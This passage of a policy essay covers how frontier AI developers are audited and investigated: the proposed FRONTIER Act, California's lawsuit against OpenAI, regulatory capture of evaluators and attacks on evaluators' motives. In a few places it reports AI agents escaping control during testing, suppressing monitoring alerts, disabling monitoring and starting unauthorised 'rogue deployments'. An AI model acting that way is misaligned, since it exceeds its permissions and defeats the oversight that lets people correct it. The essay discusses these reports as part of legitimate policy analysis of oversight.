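A developer that has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion counts as "very large" and would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally.

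Suppose a developer's framework says that staff will review monitoring alerts once a week. The auditor confirms that they do so every Monday and gives the company a good report. The IVO can object that a week is far too long. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so an attack of that length could end before staff reviewed the alerts.

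The op-ed in the Washington Examiner compares independent verification to a crash test. The FRONTIER Act's version is broader but less direct, because the IVO assesses the company's plans, governance, monitoring and success in reducing risks. The IVO could test the model itself as part of this, but its methods would depend on a plan that the Commerce Department approves.

#### Access and publication

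An IVO could demand access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules, but only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. OpenAI would find it hard to defend Apollo's list of approved employees under these rules.

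The IVO would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO another seven to say whether that is enough. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

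The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days, with a description of the redactions and the reasons for them. If a federal or state official thought a redaction went too far, a new under secretary for AI security could read the hidden passage and rule on it. METR's and Apollo's agreements have no such arbitrator. But neither the IVO nor the public could demand a review. Trade secrets would also remain a valid reason to redact, so Anthropic could probably have defended many of its November redactions under the bill.

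#### Penalties and emergency orders

A very large developer that kept an IVO out for a year could pay up to $365 million for that one violation. Even that might not deter a company that thinks it is about to win the race to build the most powerful AI.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. CAISSI can only warn the developer about such a model. A provisional order from the secretary would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

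The weakest part of the bill is its definition of acceptable risk. Under that definition, a developer has reduced its risks enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An optimistic developer could forecast benefits large enough to justify almost any danger, and an IVO would have no reliable way to prove the forecast wrong.

#### Where the bill stands

The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. Developers might therefore have avoided the Illinois audits while waiting for the federal government to license its first IVO.

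On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a different version, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

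Technology companies have less to gain from this version. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, wants a single standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. A top OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, so audits may be less of an obstacle than the dispute over state law. In early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and the sponsors will then have to reintroduce it.

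### Do compulsory audits become box-ticking?

A common objection to compulsory audits is that everyone involved learns to satisfy the rules rather than find the problems. A law has to say what the auditor must check, and documents are easier to check than dangers, so companies concentrate on their paperwork. After a few years the technology has changed but the checklist hasn't, and the company is still certified. The public may then be worse off than without an audit, because people trust the certificate.

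The objection applies strongly to the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, since a company could write a weak framework and follow it perfectly. It applies less to the IVOs, because these licensed organisations would judge whether each developer's framework is adequate. They could also change their methods as the technology changes. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law.

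Fathom (2026) adds that verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Fathom developed this model and campaigns for it, so it is not a neutral source.

But revocation is a slow way to find bad verifiers. Suppose a lax verifier approves safeguards that leave a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. There is about a 90% chance that the verifier will still have a clean record after five years. Competition could make matters worse, because the developer chooses the verifier and may prefer a lenient one.

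A better answer, which the bill's supporters rarely emphasise, is that the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. If the government did this often and without warning, it could learn which verifiers miss things, before anyone gets hurt. It could also revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. Fathom wants the government to have more such tools, so that it can push companies to close gaps early rather than wait until a catastrophe is imminent.

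The risk that audits become box-ticking is therefore a good argument for funding oversight of auditors. It is a much weaker argument for leaving evaluation voluntary, because voluntary audits can become box-ticking too, and a company can cancel a rigorous one.

### What investigators can reach

Government investigators can start from a suspicion and examine files that no access agreement covers, while auditors work within a scope set in advance.

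In October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and on 16 November he sued the company. He alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke a state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about safety. He called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

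OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The independent investigators of the break-in, whose questions covered only that incident, did not report this. Although these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK notes, they suggest a pattern.

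Now that the case is in court, each side can use discovery to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The documents can include internal messages, board minutes, early drafts of safety reports and emails about whether to delay a test. OpenAI's embedded assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, but a court could order OpenAI to hand them over if they are relevant.

In the earlier example, an engineer mentions a misbehaving agent over lunch. Bonta's lawyers could also question him under oath, whether or not OpenAI had approved him to talk to evaluators.

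In discovery, lawyers have to ask for documents and witnesses that bear on the claims in the case, so they may miss a witness whom an evaluator on site might meet by chance. Communications with the company's lawyers are usually privileged, so the company can withhold them. A judge may seal commercial secrets, and the two sides may settle before the public sees anything. Discovery is also a poor way to learn what a new model can do, since most of the evidence concerns the past.

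Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants would pay $400,000 between them if the court counted only 80 incidents, a small sum for OpenAI, but the total could be very large if it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement.

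The case could also give voluntary promises some legal force. If false assurances about safety count as a fraudulent business practice, a company that advertises its commitments under the White House Accord and then ignores them could face a similar claim.

### The FTC and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, can demand documents and testimony before it decides whether to sue. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC could compare several developers in its inquiry, which California can't easily do in its suit.

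The FTC does not necessarily side with the states, though. In July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

Congress can publish what it learns faster than courts usually do. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in in September. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and from January they will chair the committees that issue most subpoenas. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and their allies have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas his party would issue.

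Congress can vote to hold a company in contempt for defying a subpoena. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to a president who opposes strict rules for AI. A committee may therefore get more from a televised hearing, where refusing to answer is embarrassing, than from the threat of prosecution.

### Why lawsuits can make companies more secretive

When investigators can obtain more of a company's records, the company has more reason to put less in writing. Suppose an OpenAI engineer notices a hole in a sandbox. Before the lawsuit, she might have written a frank message to 20 colleagues. Now she knows that a prosecutor may read it aloud in court as proof that the company knew about the danger, so she might phone her manager instead. The hole may still get fixed, but the next team won't learn from it, and an outside evaluator who searches the records will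 find no mention of it.

In California's complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Safety researchers want companies to publish findings like these, but the complaint may make OpenAI's competitors more reluctant to do so.

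Companies can also hand sensitive reviews to their lawyers. If a law firm leads the investigation of an incident, the company has a better chance of keeping the findings privileged, although Capital One failed to protect its consultant's report. Sharing a privileged document with outsiders can destroy the privilege, which gives Anthropic a good legal reason to exclude such material from METR's access. As a result, though, METR may never see the frankest account of an incident.

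The lawsuit is still defensible. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of the problem, and companies would have little reason to stop dangerous testing if a state never sued over it. Courts can reduce the harm by counting prompt disclosure in a company's favour when they set penalties.

Legislators can make it harder to withhold safety information. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and would require very large developers and their IVOs to keep unredacted assessments and supporting materials for at least five years. It would also exempt assessment materials held by the Commerce Department from freedom of information requests. But its immunity from lawsuits would cover only the IVO, so a candid report could still help someone sue the developer.

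US aviation law offers a possible compromise, which keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, including their conclusions about the cause, out of lawsuits for damages but lets courts use the facts that the board's investigators collect. A similar rule for AI would let evaluators say frankly what went wrong without their conclusions being used in such lawsuits, while anyone harmed could still use the logs.

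## How evaluators lose their independence

Evaluators may go easy on a developer that pays them, controls their access to its next model, or employs their friends. A legal right to see every record the developer keeps doesn't make them want to find faults. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in government regulators and private auditors.

### What counts as capture

Accounts of regulatory capture usually start with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although the article never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler treated state power as something industries want, and tried to explain how relatively small groups get it. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A critic writing on ProMarket, a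 site about economics and politics, admires the article but thinks this claim goes too far. That seems right, since the EU's power to fine developers for refusing access does not look like something the developers acquired.

Other definitions of regulatory capture are broader. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), counts any process through which special interests affect what the state does as capture. By that definition, a company that corrects a factual mistake in a draft rule has captured the regulator.

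*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test for capture, adapted partly from political scientist Daniel Carpenter's chapter on detecting capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which he edited with David Moss. Under this test, a policy outcome counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through a particular mechanism. Heavy lobbying that fails is therefore not capture, nor is a bad rule that legislators wrote without industry help.

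The same test works for evaluators. Most accusers show only that an evaluator has a tie, such as a contract or a former job. A tie is a good reason to look for capture, but to prove it, an accuser also has to find a distorted result and show that the tie caused it.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed the interviewees a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers independently classified the transcripts.

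Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, meaning that companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Influence over academics came up in 10, and "information management", such as withholding facts about a model while publicising its best uses, came up in nine. The social or intellectual status of people in the industry came up in seven, and influence over the media also came up in seven.

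Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is the classic form of capture. Most of the experts did not think US AI policy was already captured.

These numbers show how many experts thought of each mechanism, which may differ from how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and it predates nearly all the events of 2026. The study covered only influence by companies, so it doesn't show whether other groups do the same.

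Wei and colleagues deal with auditors and evaluators only briefly, but they consider them vulnerable too. One interviewee mentioned that auditors attend and speak at the same events as people from the industry. Their study and the wider literature suggest four main channels through which an evaluator can lose its independence:

- Money: the evaluator needs the developer's fees, free services or other business.
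- Information: the evaluator depends on the developer for evidence and for help in understanding it.
- Shared staff: people move between the two organisations, or hope to.
- Shared outlook: the evaluator comes to see problems as the developer does, even if nobody puts pressure on it.

According to *Law Proofing the Future*, regulatory capture is especially likely when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who realise how little they know ask the companies for help. AI evaluators know far more about models than most officials do, but only a model's developer has its logs.

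### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. In one part of the system, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to both the plant and the state regulator.

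The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

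Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample had 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
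3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits "backchecks".
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had some of those plants' readings repeated, to compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

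Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in the air, but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the backchecks put only 19% there. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that were within the limit but not low enough to look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these by about 80%, which would leave roughly 5%.

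Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come from more honest firms signing up, since the same firms were more truthful under the new terms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. If the highest 1% of readings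 are capped, the reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations, but Duflo and colleagues have evidence that those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some weaker evidence that the bonus had an effect. Duflo and colleagues explain why the changes depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, the plant can choose a lenient one. With backchecks alone, an auditor still has a reason to seem lenient, because that helps it get rehired. And an auditor assigned at random still won't take the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

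### What carries over to AI

The incentive problem also applies to AI evaluation, since AI developers usually choose their evaluators too. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

The experiment also helps evaluators answer critics who doubt their character. It suggests that we can learn more from what happens to evaluators after they report bad news than from what sort of people they are.

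An engineer can check a chimney's pollution reading by measuring again, while no instrument can measure the probability that a model would sabotage its developer, and two honest evaluators may disagree about it. But a second evaluator can check narrower claims, such as how often a model completes a hacking task or whether a monitor reads all of an agent's traffic.

Gujarat also had plenty of interchangeable auditors. In the first year 42 firms took part, all measuring the same pollutants with standard procedures. AI evaluators are fewer and much more specialised. Assigning them at random could send SecureBio to test for scheming and Apollo Research to assess how much help models give with pathogens, which would waste the expertise of both.

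Random checks also work better on auditors who take many readings. An audit team in Gujarat could cover 15 plants with three visits each. If each visit had a 20% chance of a backcheck, the team would almost certainly face at least one a year. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that publishes four reports a year would have a 41% chance (0.8^4) of avoiding every check. To make a check almost certain, the checker would have to re-examine most of the evaluator's reports.

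Honest reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that could punish the plants. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. An evaluator under a voluntary agreement has no such regulator to act on its findings, so its honesty may change the developer's behaviour less.

AI evaluators are more likely to soften a sentence or postpone a difficult question than to invent results, which nobody has shown them doing. Softened wording and postponed questions are also much harder to catch than invented results.

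### Fees, free credits and the next invitation

Accenture has the clearest commercial conflict. Anthropic pays it to evaluate safety, and the two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR found that their press releases about the evaluation did not address the possible conflict.

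Suppose Accenture earns $5 million from the evaluation and $100 million from its other business with Anthropic. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing that other business by ten percentage points, it would cost Accenture $10 million on average, twice the fee. Most of the conflict would therefore remain even if someone else paid the fee.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This demand has a precedent in US law, which restricts the other services a financial auditor can sell to its clients. In Anthropic's defence, it was open about paying Accenture directly. CNBC reported that Anthropic said the work was urgent, that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has other clients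 whose trust it could lose. There is no public evidence that Accenture has softened a finding, so the case doesn't meet the test for capture. But Anthropic could have avoided the question by hiring a firm that didn't also sell Anthropic's products.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, though its *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of their models. It could now afford more of its own computing, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model.

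METR reviewed four companies in early 2026 and thanked them for more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received in earlier projects. It tentatively planned a similar review for late 2026, which those companies could decline. A developer may also have some influence over an evaluator's text even when it isn't paying the evaluator. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final version.

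Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence is about more than pay. He asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Nonprofits that rely on invitations face this problem too. For-profit evaluators also have investors to satisfy. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026. Its investors presumably expect it to grow, which may be harder if the largest developers dislike its results.

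Evaluators can't do much about the developer's control of information, but keeping their tests secret sometimes helps. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement under which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer that can't see the prompts can't train its model to answer them. But secrecy doesn't help an evaluator that needs the developer's incident logs.

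### Former colleagues, spouses and shared offices

Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports the marriage and METR's response that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

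METR has disclosed other ties to AI companies, according to NPR. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Some people directly involved in one of METR's evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. Someone who moves from a developer to an evaluator knows where problems are likely to be, but may still have friends at the company or own shares in it. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it, which is the usual concern about the "revolving door" in government. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI companies influence their regulators. It found some cases in which former policymakers later advised or worked for major AI companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study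 maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

METR's answer about Christiano is reasonable for the July break-in. But an investigator whose spouse sits on the foundation's board would have a direct conflict of interest in any future investigation of OpenAI, and should not take part in one.

Those responding to complaints about staff usually say that expertise is scarce. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need people with expertise, and that "their careers have crossed" with those of people at AI companies. AI companies and safety officials similarly say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of the leading developers are well suited to evaluate models.

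The argument against banning former AI company staff from working for evaluators is strong. Few people outside the leading companies have managed a very large training run, so a ban would exclude many of those who would notice if something was wrong with one. It would also discourage employees with doubts about their company from leaving to work for an evaluator.

But the argument is much weaker when applied to who works on which case. A former Anthropic employee can assess OpenAI, and METR can assign someone whose spouse has no connection with the company. METR says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias". Scarcity might justify an exception when only one person can do the job, but the evaluator should explain the exception in its report.

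A shared outlook is harder to deal with because it can weaken evaluators' independence without anyone doing anything wrong. METR and Redwood let their worry about deterring developers affect what they wrote about the break-in, though nobody had paid them to. Evaluators who spend months on site will also see how hard the safety staff work, and may start to judge the company by its effort. Some psychologists believe auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

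Gujarat gives some reason for optimism, since the same auditors became more truthful under a new system. But that system gave them a clear right answer to aim for. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted measures could do little about this kind of influence. It might help to include people from fields such as nuclear safety or aviation, who know less about AI but haven't spent years with the people they are assessing.

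### Are evaluators captured by their donors?

Some critics make the opposite charge, that evaluators belong to a network of donors and researchers who fear an AI catastrophe, and that this network pays for alarming results to get stricter rules. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Officials have also used these ties politically.

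The charge should face the same test as the charge of capture by industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly argues that groups outside the regulated industry could also influence an AI regulator, since AI threatens the interests of lawyers, universities, media companies and others. Donors with strong beliefs could have a similar influence, and evaluators themselves benefit from compulsory audits, which create work for them. Fathom's chief executive told CNBC that the organization, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, helped draft parts of the FRONTIER Act.

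Donors can influence evaluators through money, staff and a shared outlook, but they have less control over information. A donor can end a grant but can't cut off an evaluator's access to a model. How much METR relies on its donors depends on how many it has and whether losing any one of them could cripple it. The total it has raised doesn't show this, so METR should make public who pledged the money and how much each donor gave.

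Evaluators report reassuring findings as well as alarming ones. METR's review of four companies found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without permission, but couldn't make these deployments highly robust. Alex Mallen of Redwood called the evidence that current models don't game their tasks for a very long-term goal "really good news". These examples don't prove that donors have no influence, but they are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge, that donors pay for alarming findings.

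Donors are more likely to influence which questions evaluators ask. A donor who worries about human extinction will probably fund tests for sabotage before tests for discrimination in hiring. The experts in the study by Wei and colleagues named agenda-setting more than any other mechanism of industry influence, and donors can also set the agenda by deciding what to fund. To show capture, though, a critic would have to show that the public lost out, for example because a government relied on these evaluators and neglected other harms. Even then, the best response would be to fund more tests of the neglected harms, because a finding that an agent can escape its monitor is still true if the donor who funded the test feared that result.

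Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies' accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, because the accusations seem to serve the companies' interests. A developer benefits if people dismiss its evaluators as captured by donors, but this motive doesn't make the accusation false, just as a donor's motives don't make an evaluator's findings false.

### Which remedies would work?

The main proposals address different kinds of dependence, so the right one depends on the evaluator.

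| Remedy | What it reduces | Evidence from Gujarat | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funds | Dependence on the developer's fees | Part of the successful package | Leaves access and other business untouched |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Part of the successful package | Few evaluators in each specialty |
| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | The old system had it, and false reports were common | Each new team has to learn the company's systems |
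| Disclosure | Hidden ties | Not tested | Leaves the ties in place |
| Second audits | Careless or softened findings | Part of the successful package | Costly, and broad judgements have no known right answer |

A pooled fund would help most with Accenture, but only if Accenture also gave up its other business with Anthropic or stopped evaluating Anthropic. It would do little for METR, which takes no fees. METR needs a guarantee that it won't lose access because of what it publishes.

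A third party could provide that guarantee by assigning evaluators, if developers had to accept whoever it sent. Because evaluators specialise, the third party could list the organisations qualified to examine a particular subject, remove any with a serious conflict of interest, and choose at random from the rest. Even a random choice between two would make it harder for a developer to shop around. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the company choose from the licensed verifiers.

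Whoever assigns evaluators would also need protection from capture. A government agency might want to please the industry, and a committee of evaluators might favour its members. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They model it on the body that has overseen American company auditors since 2002. Such a body could also assign evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't reward an evaluator for accepting weaker terms, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction.

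Rotating evaluators is the least promising remedy on its own. In Gujarat, plants had to change audit firms after three years, but they also chose the next firm. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for company auditors, but the 2002 reform did not include it. In AI, rotation would also replace an evaluator just as it had become familiar with a developer's systems.

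Disclosure takes little effort, and evaluators can start immediately. AEF-1 already includes questions about conflicts of interest. But voluntary disclosure exposes the most open organisations to the most criticism. Much of what the public knows about METR's ties comes from METR, while an evaluator that discloses nothing may appear more independent than it is. Brundage and colleagues are right to want compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and the rule should also cover significant donors and close personal ties.

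A second audit would be the most direct check on whether an evaluator had been lenient with a developer. Another team could get the same logs and record its conclusions before seeing the first team's report. If the two teams disagreed, readers would learn that either one team had missed something or the question was harder than it looked. But two teams with the same outlook could still make the same mistake.

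Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that could partly solve the problem of having no known right answer to compare an evaluator's report against. Someone secretly changes the thing an inspector is supposed to measure, then checks whether the inspector reports the change. In AI, an assigner could ask a developer to plant a flaw in a copy of its monitoring system, such as a setting that hides an agent's traffic. If the evaluator didn't report the flaw, the assigner might not know whether the evaluator was careless or lenient, but would have good reason to send someone else next time. The developer would have to tell only a few people about the flaw, and choose people who were unlikely to talk informally with the evaluator.

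## How officials come to treat evaluators and critics as opponents

An official who doubts an evaluator's independence can ask about its contracts, donors and staff. The official can also attack its motives, which takes less work and is much harder to answer. Adversarial framing means presenting evaluators or critics as opponents with hostile aims, so that people judge their findings by their supposed motives. It can work in three steps:

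1. An official attaches a label to a group, such as "doomer" or "censor".
2. People read what the group says through the label and stop asking whether it is true.
3. The label affects a decision about someone's job, contract or visa.

Officials often label an evaluator or critic an opponent but take no further action, and if that person loses a contract, there may be another reason. Separating what officials said openly, what they did, and what only unnamed sources have reported helps show how far a case went.

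The best-documented case is Anthropic, an AI developer that criticises government policy but is not an independent evaluator. It sells products to the government and has far more money than any evaluator. Its case still matters to evaluators because officials have applied some of the same labels to them and because the court rulings could affect other organisations that work with the government.

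### Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering

In an essay published in October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

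Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) praised Vice President Vance's recent comments on AI. Amodei also wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" and listed the company's work with federal agencies, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

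Sacks's suspicion was reasonable because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that small ones can't, and Anthropic had supported California's SB 53. Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending also rose from $180,000 in early 2024 to $1.1 million by the end of 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*.

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they cover Anthropic but not startups. To prove his charge of regulatory capture, Sacks would have had to show that the law was bad for the public and that Anthropic's influence had produced it. Even if Anthropic profited from its warnings, they could still be true.

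Sacks's post announced no action against Anthropic, but anyone who believed it could dismiss every later warning from the company as exaggeration serving the same strategy. Other opponents have instead used the warnings as a reason to side against the company. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon in a lawsuit Anthropic had brought, and cited the company's own statements about the threat from advanced AI.

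### "Doomers" and effective altruists

In September 2026, two days after Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down and other AI executives joined him, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax". The Defense Department attacked the effective altruism movement, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X.

Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, collected other on-the-record remarks from the same days. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, no longer czar but still an adviser, said that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

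These officials had a real network in mind. Donors linked to effective altruism have funded AI safety work for years, and one of them, Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Scribner says Time magazine found that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, though neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, identifies as an effective altruist. These donors were never chosen by voters, and it is fair to ask how much they influence policy.

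The effective altruism label is applied to many people who have little in common. Sam Altman had also warned about the pace of AI, and many people who worry about losing control of AI have no connection to the movement. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, thinks the Trump administration attacks effective altruism to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The movement is a convenient target because about 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of its members leaned left.

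The attacks may not be working. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, a fear Trump had called a hoax. One poll can't show whether the attacks changed anyone's mind.

The dispute soon extended to evaluators. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the one about METR's ties to effective altruism, because an evaluator who wants to please AI companies has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of their products. If officials dismiss reassuring reports by citing company ties and alarming ones by citing effective altruism, no METR report could persuade them.

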